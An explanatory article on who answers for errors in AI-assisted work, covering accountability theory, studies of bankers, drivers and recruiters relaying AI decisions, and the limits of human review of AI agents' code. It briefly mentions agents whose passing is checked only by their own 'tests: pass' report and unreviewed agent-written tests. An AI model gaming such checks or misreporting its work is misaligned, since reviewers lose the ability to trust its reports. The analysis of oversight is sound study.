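# How AI at work changes who answers for results and errors

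## What it means to answer for work done with AI

Responsibility for work done with artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who decides, who checks, who explains and who bears the consequences when a person and a computer system produce something together. The question arises wherever people use AI to write documents, read medical scans, assess loans or change software. Existing laws, professional codes and office habits cover work that people do alone or in teams, but most of them assume that everyone involved is a person who can be questioned afterwards. Researchers in law, philosophy, public administration and computing study what happens when that assumption fails. Their terms can be confusing because "responsible" has several meanings, and when AI is involved, a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

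### A budget memo with a wrong figure

In this invented case, a firm wants to rent a second warehouse. An analyst in the finance team gives an AI assistant the draft lease and a spreadsheet of running costs, and asks for a two-page budget memo. The rent in the lease is $41,000 a month, but the assistant writes $41,000 a quarter, so the memo gives the yearly rent as $164,000 instead of $492,000. The analyst reads the draft, softens two sentences and forwards it to her manager, who has a dozen other documents to get through that afternoon and signs it. The firm takes the warehouse, finds it can't afford it, and pays $300,000 to get out of the lease.

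The assistant caused the error by writing "quarter" where the lease had "month". *Causal responsibility* means having made a difference to what happened, so even a storm can have it. The $300,000 loss had several causes, since it would not have happened if the analyst had opened the lease or if the manager had wondered why the warehouse was so cheap. The executive's decision to buy the assistant was another cause.

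*Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a position and exists before anything goes wrong. In this firm, it is unclear whose duty it was to catch the error. Before the assistant arrived, the analyst copied the rent out of the lease herself, so finding the number and checking it were the same act. Her job description didn't mention comparing figures with the source because it didn't need to. After the assistant arrived, the manager assumed that she still checked the figures, while she assumed that his review covered it.

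*Moral responsibility* is about who deserves blame, and on most accounts that depends on what a person knew, or ought to have known, and how much control she had. The analyst could have opened the lease in two minutes, so she probably deserves some blame. But if she handles thirty memos a day and her boss allows five minutes for each, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace, even though her actions and their effects are the same. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody meets the conditions for blame but the harm still seems to call for someone to be responsible.

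*Legal responsibility* is whatever the law assigns to a party, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. The firm owes the landlord the money because it signed the lease, no matter which employee misread the rent. Whether the firm can recover any of that money from the company that sold the assistant depends mostly on the contract between them.

The firm bears the consequences here by paying the landlord, but the analyst may also lose a promotion, which needn't involve a court or contract. None of the four kinds of responsibility quite settles who must explain the mistake. The manager may have to account for a mistake he didn't cause and deserves little blame for, simply because his name is on the memo.

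### An actor and a forum

The core of accountability is having to explain what one did. The most useful definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. Critics had accused the European Union of serious accountability deficits, and Bovens kept the concept narrow so that he could establish whether a deficit existed. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

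In the memo case, the forum might be the firm's finance committee, with the manager as the actor. He has to tell the committee how the figure got into the memo and why he thought the memo was safe to sign. The members can question him further ("did anyone look at the lease?"), decide that his review fell short, and take away his power to approve spending. If they let him off, the process still counts as accountability, because they could have penalized him. If the committee only asks for a "lessons learned" form that no one reads, it is not acting as a forum, even if he fills in the form honestly.

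People also use "accountable" as a compliment for someone who is conscientious and owns up without prompting. The analyst might be accountable in that sense even if nobody in the firm ever questions her. Bovens's sense concerns the arrangement around a person, not her character. Software that keeps excellent logs isn't accountable in his sense either, though the logs may help someone else give an account.

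*An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the relationship as a series of steps that take place essentially after the event. In that account, the actor supplies information and reasons, and a debate before the forum may follow. The paper also cites the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose list of what accountability involves begins with the detective work of establishing the facts and assigning causes. That is already hard in the memo case, where the committee wants to know where "quarter" came from and the only trace may be a chat session that the analyst closed weeks ago.

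If a committee member asks the assistant itself about the rent, it will return a fluent reply and quite possibly an apology. But the reply is new text, and unless the software kept the earlier session, the assistant has no record of the drafting to draw on. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a study of knowledge workers at Microsoft, points out that the process behind an AI system's contribution is often opaque and that its agreement may reflect how its makers trained it. An apology on request is a good example of such agreement.

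Imposing consequences is harder, because the committee has no fine, warning or demotion that would affect the assistant. The firm can cancel its subscription and the vendor can retrain the model, and both may be sensible. But the vendor bears the financial loss from a cancellation, and retraining is only a little like an employee learning from a reprimand.

Regulators and courts hold companies to account even though companies aren't human, so the assistant's lack of human feelings can't be the whole explanation for why it can't answer for its work. A company also owns assets, holds licences that a regulator can withdraw, and has officers who answer questions on its behalf, and the assistant has none of these. A legislature could in principle give software something to lose, such as a fund for paying claims, but people would have to put in the money and speak for the software, so the accountable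 party would again be a person or an organisation.

Choudhuri and colleagues start from the view that humans can take ownership, be held to account and repair relationships, while AI may not bear those obligations. Yet the 802 workers they surveyed about AI co-workers disagreed over whether AI should own outcomes. Some of the disagreement may be about words, since "owning" a task can mean just following it through to the end, which software can do, or it can mean answering for the task when it fails.

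### Assistants and agents

In the memo case, the assistant writes a draft and a person decides what to do with it. An AI *agent* carries out steps of the task itself, with limited human input. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) describes the difference for programmers. A coding assistant suggests something when the developer asks a question or opens a file. An agent may look up the reported fault, edit several files, update the tests and submit all the changes together for approval. The developer remains formally responsible for what goes into the product in both cases, but Melo worries that an agent's work may involve many steps that no developer can realistically inspect.

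The same product can often work either way, so its label is not a reliable guide. The difference is whether a person makes a decision before the system's output takes effect. In the warehouse example, an agent would read the lease, fill in the budget form and submit it to the leasing department without the analyst reviewing it first.

An AI system can also take over a decision without being much of an agent. Software that approves or refuses loans may perform only one step, but that step is the decision. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) therefore separates *authority*, which lies with whoever issues the consequential decision, from *accountability*, which lies with whoever must justify it, explain it or bear its consequences. This notion of accountability is worth splitting further, because the person who explains and the party that pays are often different, as in the memo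 case, where the manager explains and the firm pays.

AI assistants are now common at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, as of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that workers use AI most often for writing, research and problem-solving, which are mostly tasks for assistants. Gallup's figures don't count agents separately, but agents are in routine use at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

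AI agents can now finish long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the hours a human expert would need, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at tasks of about a human work week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

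These are mostly software tasks with a checkable answer, and many of the human times are estimates. Everyday work is messier. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. When the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

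An AI agent that succeeds half the time is difficult to use for someone who has to answer for the result. When METR looked at how GPT-5, an older model, did on tasks close to its limit, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks the agent would reliably complete could hand those over and keep the others. Otherwise, she has to check all of the agent's work.

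### Four things that move separately

When a firm adopts AI, responsibility for deciding, checking, explaining and bearing the consequences can shift. These responsibilities can shift separately, and problems start when they end up with different people or when nobody holds one of them. The warehouse memo illustrates this.

| | Analyst writes the memo herself | Assistant drafts, analyst forwards | Agent writes and submits |
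|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which rent figure goes in | Analyst | Assistant proposes, analyst accepts | Agent |
| Checking the figure | Analyst, in the act of copying it, then manager | Analyst, as an extra job that she may skip, then manager | Nobody, unless the firm builds in a stop |
| Explaining it to the finance committee | Analyst and manager | Analyst and manager | Manager, or whoever set up the agent |
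| Bearing the cost | Firm, plus some damage to two careers | The same | The same, though the careers may be different ones |

The top row changes completely from left to right, while the bottom row hardly changes. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an *accountability-authority asymmetry*: a worker must answer for an outcome that the AI system partly or wholly decided. If she also takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, she is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

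Splitting up these four things is not new. Managers have always signed memos that other people drafted, and it works tolerably well because people can pass questions down the line. The committee asks the manager, the manager asks the analyst, and if a trainee looked up the rent, the analyst asks the trainee. Everyone on the line can give a reason and has something to lose. The line stops when it reaches an AI system. Melo makes a similar observation about programming teams, where a developer can usually ask a human colleague why they made a change and what risks remain. When an AI assistant made the choice, either the analyst answers for it as though it were her own, or the question goes to the vendor, who owes the finance committee only what is in the contract.

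In the memo case, the firm could fix this with a rule that anyone who forwards a number must have seen its source. Looking up one rent figure takes two minutes, and the analyst would again be the one who decides, checks and explains. But an agent that does a week's worth of work may produce hundreds of such numbers, and under the same rule the analyst would have to redo much of that work.

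## When the AI decides and the worker explains

The analyst with the warehouse memo could have opened the lease and corrected the rent, but a banker whose computer has refused a customer's loan often can't correct the decision. She still has to tell the customer, who will want to know why.

### A door that closes itself

The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, used a door in Paris to explain how duties like hers come about. People tend to leave doors open, and in winter the heat escapes. The building's managers can train every visitor to close the door, pay a porter, or fit a mechanical closer. Latour uses *delegation* to mean handing over a large effort so that only a small one remains. To find out what a device contributes, he imagines what people would have to do without it.

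A door closer with a strong spring does the porter's job, but it slams the door. People who work in the building learn to go through quickly and keep their distance from each other, while strangers get bloody noses. Latour borrows the term *prescription* from Madeleine Akrich for the behaviour that a device imposes on the people around it. A hydraulic piston stops the slamming, but it gets its energy from whoever pushes the door, so Latour's grandmother and small nephews can't get in unaided. Both devices save a lot of work, but they also create some for the people using the door, who usually didn't choose the device.

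The same exercise works for a loan system. Without the system, a banker reads the application, weighs income against debts, and decides. She can easily explain the decision to the customer because she knows her own reasons. Once the bank delegates the decision to the system, she still has to explain it, but she must reconstruct the reasons or admit that she doesn't know them. Latour is less useful on who should answer for a refusal, because he deliberately declines to treat people and devices as different kinds of actor, and a customer with a complaint has to tell them apart.

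### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Lee and colleagues drew their idea of an accountability-authority asymmetry from interviews with 16 US workers. Six were doctors, including two radiologists, and five worked in banks, including two branch managers. The other five, whom the researchers group under "management", were two crew members at chain outlets, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. All had used an AI system at work for at least three months, and they demonstrated it to the interviewer at their workplaces in sessions of about an hour and a half. The sessions took place no later than 2024, when a design exercise from them was published, so the workers were talking about software that flags, scores and schedules, not today's agents.

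The researchers compared who issued each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences. They found the AI in three roles.

| | AI as assistant (doctors) | AI as arbiter (bankers) | AI as manager (crew, recruiter, analyst and others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The doctor | The underwriting system | The system sets the default |
| Who can contest it | The doctor, as a normal part of the job | The banker, barely | The worker, who must justify it |
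| Who explains | The doctor | The banker, to the customer | Whoever departs from the default |
| Who absorbs the consequences | The doctor, who owns the outcome, and the patient | The customer, who goes without the loan, and the banker, who faces the customer | Workers with the worse assignments, and colleagues when someone ignores the system |
| What the worker needs | Warnings about when the output is unreliable | Reasons to pass on, and a way to record exceptions | Sight of the allocation rules, and a way to challenge them |

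The doctors mostly complained that the software did little to help them check it. One radiologist wanted a warning when the thickness or angle of the scan slices might make the detector worse at finding a bleed, or when the scan didn't resemble the training data. He also pointed out that experts and trainees got the same display. An expert wants a brief signal to compare with her own reading, while a trainee needs the reasoning explained. Another doctor found the tools too opaque to learn from during her training and started using them only after she had developed her own judgement.

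The bankers no longer made the decision. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an *explainer-of-record*, the person who answers to the customer for the bank's automated decision. A 21-year-old banker said that customers ask her, not the system, why they didn't get the loan. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and all he could say was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Sometimes the system gave him only "no" or "refer with caution". Being a branch manager didn't help much either. The two managers remembered customers whose bankruptcies began with a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, but the system gave them few ways to record that.

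These workers most wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer. In the design exercise, the bankers drew up explanations for customers, not themselves. Most research on explaining AI treats the user as the audience, which would miss the bankers' problem of explaining decisions to customers.

The asymmetry is widest in banks, though even there it is narrower than the word suggests. The banker has to explain the AI's refusal and put up with the customer's frustration, but the customer goes without the money, and the bank takes the loss on bad loans. A junior banker who relays a credit committee's refusal is in much the same position, except that she can call the committee.

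In the management group, workers had to explain themselves only when they departed from the system. A crew member compared the scheduling system to a new manager, with a person visiting once a week to check that staff followed it. The recruiting director said his team usually went along with the AI's recommendation, and that once it appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". He could still choose something else, but a recruiter whose decision turns out to be wrong has a lot to explain if they rejected the recommendation, and can point to it if they followed it.

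The recruiting director's software and the radiologist's software both only made recommendations. But doctors are expected to overrule software as part of their practice, while the recruiters needed a strong reason to do so. The software's role therefore depends on the employer as much as on the product. If a hospital began demanding a written justification for every disagreement with the detector, the detector's role would change from assistant to manager even though its code stayed the same.

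Crew members cared more about patterns in the assignments than about any single one. One wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar. He guessed that the system favoured faster workers, but had no way to find out. He also missed talking to managers and other workers, which is how people used to raise such questions. The supply chain analyst, by contrast, complained that people who ignore the system break everything for everyone else.

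Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, found that human managers' authority in warehouses combined with algorithmic tracking instead of giving way to it, so workers there have to deal with both.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the AI's role overlaps almost completely with the sector, since the doctors had assistants and the bankers had arbiters. The bankers may have felt exposed because a machine had made the decision, or because refusing people money face to face is unpleasant however the bank decides. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. They also interviewed only workers, not customers or the people who bought and designed the systems, so a bank might have an appeal route that its branch staff never mentioned.

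Other research suggests the sector doesn't fully determine the worker's role, and lending doesn't have to work the way Lee's bankers described. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, looked at credit decisions in which front-desk staff and risk analysts work alongside automated models, and considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

Some drivers face the same predicament as the bankers. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service. Its software matches passengers, sets the route and chooses the order of stops, and the drivers get little training in how it does so. When passengers ask why the van is taking a detour, drivers give whatever explanation seems plausible, for example that another passenger has joined or that this is the most efficient route overall.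 One driver described apologising for delays "like I'm the one who's late".

The drivers' formal duties don't include explaining, but passengers rate the rides and the ratings count in the drivers' evaluations, so keeping quiet is risky. One driver admitted to speeding to make up lost time. In the cases that Sohn and colleagues describe, the software was working as intended, saving time for the passengers as a group by lengthening the trip for whoever was in the van during the detour.

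### Explanations that win people over

Lee and colleagues suggest giving workers better explanations to pass on. Consultants at a large German bank already had something similar but hid it.

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, compared the bank with a biotechnology company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. They studied each for two to six years, and observed and interviewed the clients as well as the workers. In all three, management had given an AI system a decision that specialists used to make. The specialists couldn't easily overrule the system, but still had to present the result.

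Since 2017, the bank's loan consultants have entered the customer's data and clicked "make a decision". If the system refuses the loan, it also produces a page of bullet points that approximates the reasons. Consultants kept the screen turned away from customers and gave reasons of their own, which Mayer and colleagues call *masking*. One found it convenient to blame new income thresholds caused by inflation, since the customer couldn't know any better. Consultants did this partly because the page often made no sense to them. One was baffled when the system refused someone with an above-average income and no debts, and the page listed an "unstable financial situation" as the reason. They also feared that customers would stop coming if they saw how little consultants now contributed.

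One consultant told a customer that the problem was his credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he was unaware of. If the consultant had made this up, as consultants sometimes did, the customer would have gone home to look for a debt that didn't exist. The American loan officer's "I don't know" is less comforting than such an answer, but it is true. The consultant's reasons made the conversation look like accountability, but no amount of questioning could have revealed why the system refused the customer.

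Masking lasted at the bank because nobody challenged it. Most customers apply for a loan once or a few times over several years, and they either assume the consultant knows best or try another bank. By the researchers' last visit, in 2025, a bank manager was worried that customers would no longer see the point of branches.

The biotechnology company breeds plants, and its specialist sorters used to judge seeds by eye and by hand. Then management brought in machines that sort each seed on the spot, using machine learning and imaging, including X-rays. At first the sorters masked too, telling the supply chain managers that a batch had poor colour whether or not colour explained the machine's decision. But these managers dealt with the sorters regularly and needed specifics to decide which country should get which batch, so they complained. The sorters studied the machine's images until they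 could connect certain patterns with traits such as late emergence, and they ran small research projects to compare the images with results in the field. They began going through the images with the managers every week. The machines still made the decisions, but the sorters' explanations now related to the seeds themselves.

In the recruitment department, explaining the AI's answer turned into pressure to accept it. Senior managers there had never thought much of the recruiters' judgement. In 2018, the firm introduced a system that scored job candidates on personality traits, and recruiters lost access to CVs and motivation letters. They still saw the scores as an opportunity, and put them on their slides without their own opinions, because managers found data harder to dismiss. One recruiter admitted having no clue why the system had picked the traits it displayed.

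The managers were impressed until they tried to use the scores, and one asked whether 59 was good or bad. Recruiters and developers then spent four months working on an automatic report that compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees, flagged weak traits and proposed interview questions about them. Managers began asking candidates to explain a low score on "openness to experience". One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but admired her intelligence, and cited her top AI score as a reason to hire her.

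The recruiters had picked the comparison groups and written the score descriptions themselves, but the report looked like neutral output from the software. A manager who thought the comparison was wrong would not have known to take it up with a recruiter. Mayer and colleagues define explaining practices as efforts to make clients understand and accept AI decisions. These recruiters gained considerable acceptance, although neither they nor the managers understood the decisions well.

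Mayer and colleagues conclude that how specialists explain AI decisions depends on whether clients regard their expertise as special and whether the two sides meet often enough for the specialists to learn what clients need. The three cases fit this conclusion but can't test it. The clients who met the specialists often were also colleagues who could make trouble for them, while the bank's customers were members of the public, so power may matter as much as contact. The researchers also judge success mainly by whether clients go along with the specialist, which is weak evidence of whether the AI's decision was good.

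### Choosing what to hand over

Nobody in these cases had much say over which decisions the AI took. Product managers at Microsoft, who plan what software teams build and connect engineers with the business, usually decide for themselves which tasks to give an AI assistant. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed 885 of them between April and June 2025 and interviewed 15. Among those who don't manage other people, 62% used AI daily or almost daily. Most (73%) used it to draft or refine documents, and 12% used it for prototypes or code.

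Ulloa and colleagues found that identity, accountability, and personal and social dynamics guide these choices. Each applies to the individual, the team and the whole organisation.

Identity is about whether a task feels like part of who a person is. A former journalist refused to dilute their writing voice with AI, while many others happily gave up formatting and meeting notes. One team's leaders still expected a person to take notes, whatever the software could do. Microsoft staff were proud to be the first users of the company's own AI products, which made using them part of belonging there.

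Product managers held some tasks back from AI because they were accountable for the results. They readily delegated low-stakes work but hesitated over specifications. One who had handed a newsletter to AI explained that "it's now responsible but I am still accountable", because the newsletter went out under the product manager's own name. Another couldn't trust AI output without a quick way to check it. People also considered what their teammates would expect of the work and, at the company level, privacy, security and customers' trust.

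Delegating to AI can also affect how people feel about their work. One product manager got less satisfaction from a document that AI had drafted, while another, who is neurodivergent, found that AI made the workload less overwhelming. Colleagues who dislike AI discouraged some people from using it, and praise from managers encouraged others.

A product manager who must answer for a newsletter, and is free to write it herself, can do any task herself if she couldn't check the AI's work. This keeps authority and accountability with the same person without a formal rule. The banker has the same reason to be careful but can't act on it. It also helped that the product managers mostly delegated documents, which a person can read before sending.

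Microsoft is an unusually favourable place to study this. It sells these tools and gives its staff licences for them, and all the researchers were affiliated with Microsoft. Of the 5,111 people who received the survey, 17% answered it. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, though 47% of respondents who didn't manage staff cited poor quality or inaccuracy as a limit on their use. The framework is also based on what people said they consider. The usage logs showed how often someone queried Microsoft's assistant, but not which tasks they had decided to keep for themselves.

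Even at Microsoft, the choice was limited. A quarter of the managers mentioned pressure from leadership to drive adoption. One product manager said that staff had "no choice but to use GenAI at work", and another described colleagues publicising trivial AI experiments because they feared for their jobs. These people could still choose which tasks to use AI for, but not whether to use it at all.

One worker's free choice to use AI can also create work for others. A product manager described spending a lot of effort improving contributions from colleagues who had clearly used AI and not revised the result. The manager had no say in whether they used AI but still had to fix their work.

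## Why review and sign-off can become a formality

Most organisations deal with these problems by having a person review what the AI system drafts or decides and sign off before it takes effect. If it goes wrong, there is someone to question. But sign-off doesn't always solve these problems, since the warehouse memo was signed too.

### What the person who signs needs

Sign-off is a meaningful check if the person signing has time to look for mistakes, the competence to recognise them, the information that would reveal them, and the power to refuse. The manager who signed the memo was short of time and hadn't seen the lease. The bankers had no power to change the answer. The recruiting director's team could reject the AI's recommendation but had to be ready to defend doing so.

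*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, sets out similar conditions, with a way for an organisation to measure each. To check reviewers' competence, the organisation plants faults and counts how many each reviewer catches without help. To check whether they have enough time, it compares how long reviews take with how long reviewers have. The paper also asks reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. Its simplest test is the override rate. By that test, someone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing, even if the documented process counts their work as review.

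### Sixty changes a day

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that these conditions fail together once AI agents produce work faster than people can check it. They consider software teams in which agents write changes to a program, automated tests run, and a person approves each change before it goes live.

One paper separates *authority*, the formal right to approve a decision, from *capacity*, the ability to understand in the time available what the decision does and how it could fail, well enough to answer for it. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when someone has put a decision into effect and nobody had both authority and capacity for it. This can happen even when everyone has followed the procedure correctly.

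The argument compares the number of decisions per day that need approval (*G*) with the number that reviewers can properly verify (*H*). While G is no larger than H, reviewers can understand what they approve. As G grows past H, they have less time for each decision. Beyond some multiple of H, which depends on the work and the reviewer, they have too little time to understand anything, and approval continues only as a formality.

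Suppose a team's AI agents produce 60 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours, but the team's reviewers have only six hours a day between them. They can review 18 changes properly (30%) and leave 42 unread, or spend six minutes on each change.

Whether it is better to read 18 changes or skim all 60 depends on what a person can find in six minutes. If six of the 60 changes contain a serious fault, reading 18 at random will find an average of 1.8 of them a day, assuming the reviewers miss nothing in what they read. Skimming all 60 does better if a six-minute look catches more than 30% of the faults. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that it catches practically none, because they think verification collapses at the threshold instead of getting gradually worse. They offer no data for this and say that none is needed, but it probably is, because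 six minutes may be plenty to spot a password left in the code and useless for judging whether the change was a good idea.

The case for reading some changes closely, instead of skimming all of them, is stronger on accountability. Reviewers who read 18 of 60 changes can answer for those 18 and say openly that nobody read the other 42. Reviewers who skim all 60 have signed off on every change but may be unable to explain any of them. In the records, an approval after 20 minutes of reading looks the same as one after a glance.

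Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding more automated tests, the obvious remedy, makes matters worse. Passing the tests doesn't establish that they are sufficient or that the change does what anyone wanted. Each new test puts another green tick on the reviewer's screen, but she still has the same six hours. Ticks are quicker to read than code, so she reads more ticks and less code, and over time she becomes worse at reading code. After a failure, she points to the ticks, which may rest on the agent's own report. In one of their illustrations, the program that validates an agent's work only looks for the words "tests: pass" in the agent's message.

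This leaves out tests, which can reject broken changes before they reach the reviewer. If good tests also cut the reading time per change from 20 minutes to 15, the reviewer could cover 24 changes in six hours instead of 18. Covering all 60 would require cutting the reading time to six minutes, and the team could cancel that gain the next day by running more agents. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better tools move the threshold, but argue that people can always cross it again.

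There is some indirect evidence that reviewers' attention drifts to the easy problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but found no additional high-severity defects.

To get out of a responsibility vacuum, Romanchuk and Bondar suggest producing less, making someone answerable for whole batches of changes, or letting the system deploy its own work and treating the results as the organisation's liability. They say little about hiring more reviewers. The team in the example needs 14 more reviewer-hours a day, which is expensive but may be worth paying for if the changes are valuable, so leaving the vacuum in place is partly a budget decision.

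### What happens on software teams

Public software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, keep a record of who reviewed what. A developer or an AI agent proposes a change as a *pull request*, and others can comment on it before it joins the main program. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and found no recorded review for 61% of them.

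That sounds like the responsibility vacuum, but the comparison with human work is less dramatic. Many projects in the full sample may review very little of anything. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, the numbers came out like this:

| | AI-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
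| Only AI reviewers | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments that give an AI agent instructions | 26% | 2% |

People took part in reviewing AI-written code about as often as human-written code, but they did different things. A quarter of the human comments on AI-written code told an agent what to do next, such as fix a failed test. The comments that Duma and colleagues count as human review also include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which may not reflect much reading. However, GitHub records comments but not reading, and a developer who asked an agent for a change may have read it carefully before accepting it.

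Some projects seem to choose which AI-written changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects that accept some changes without review. Among AI-written changes, 69% of tests, 41% of refactoring (tidying code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes went unreviewed, compared with 8% to 14% of human-written changes of each type. The unreviewed share of AI-written changes also fell steadily over the period studied. Apart from the tests, this looks like sensible triage by risk. If an agent writes a poor test and nobody reviews it, passing that test is little evidence that a later change works.

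AI-written code can take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*. The median respondent spent about three hours a week on review, and 47% expected to spend more time on it in five years, 30% about the same and 23% less. At 20 minutes a change, three hours covers nine changes, so the invented team above, whose agents produce 300 changes in a five-day week, would need 34 developers reviewing that much to read everything.

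Although the survey questions didn't focus on AI, many respondents brought it up. Several hoped that AI would deal with routine faults before a person looked, leaving people to think about design. One predicted having to review the code "and also the AI review of the code". Another doubted that AI could both write and review code, since it would miss its own mistakes. These are forecasts from people who volunteered for a survey, but they describe a recognisable extra task, as the reviewer now has to judge both the change and how far to believe the AI's opinion of it.

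In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners what makes it hard to review AI-written changes that span several files. The participants grouped their complaints and voted on which were dangerous, and trust received 12 of the 17 votes. An agent presents its most doubtful lines as confidently as its safest ones, and nobody can usefully ask it why it chose them. A reviewer who can't tell which parts are risky has to read everything with the same care, or guess.

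Seven of the practitioners returned to design a better workflow. It starts with an overview of the whole change, moves to individual files with a risk rating for each, and ends with small pieces of code that belong together. The risk rating is higher for files and lines that people have rarely changed in the past. Another screen, the "Judge", shows an AI system's verdict on the code as traffic lights. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues admit that the verdict is as opaque as the code itself, and they suggest using it to direct attention, not as an authority.

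Of 43 developers who watched a demonstration of the tool, 63% expected it to reduce their reviewing effort. None of them had used it on real work, and 35% had attended the earlier workshops. The researchers discarded 54 of the 97 survey responses because they appeared to be AI-generated.

Clearer interfaces may not make review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. An organisation that judged its reviews by how confident reviewers felt would wrongly conclude that they had become more accurate.

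People sometimes choose to check AI's work less carefully. Those interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when they trusted the AI, which is a reasonable way to use limited attention. But they also described approving steps and asking for fixes without thinking about the content, checking only whether the final result worked. Some realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

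### Watching a machine that rarely fails

This difficulty is much older than generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in process plants and on flight decks. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. One of those tasks is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

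Bainbridge cites vigilance studies that found even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers can likewise click an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

The operator's skills also fade when she doesn't use them. Someone who used to run the plant by hand may be inexperienced again after a few years of monitoring, and she will probably have to take over in an unusual situation that calls for more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of supervisors relied on skills from manual work that later generations would never acquire. The doctor who avoided AI tools until she had formed her own judgement was protecting herself against this.

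The hardest of the ironies is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

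A code reviewer has an easier time than a plant operator in some ways, because a pull request can wait and the half-hour limit applies to watching a display, not to reading a document. But both are affected when faults are rare. If agents improve until one change in 200 has a serious fault, a reviewer who reads 18 a day will receive one about every 11 working days. She will have good reason to expect that the next change is fine, and little practice at noticing when it isn't.

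Governments nevertheless rely heavily on human checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made entirely by machines, the best known being Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines this precisely, but they broadly call for a reviewer who can overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh other information.

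Green's first objection is that people defer to a system when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the scores would have released, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

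The other objection is that the policies let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and reassure the public that an official has the final word. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions even gives the agency a reason to add a token human, because any nominal involvement may take the decision outside the rule. Some of the scrutiny then shifts from the vendor and the agency to the official who approved the decision.

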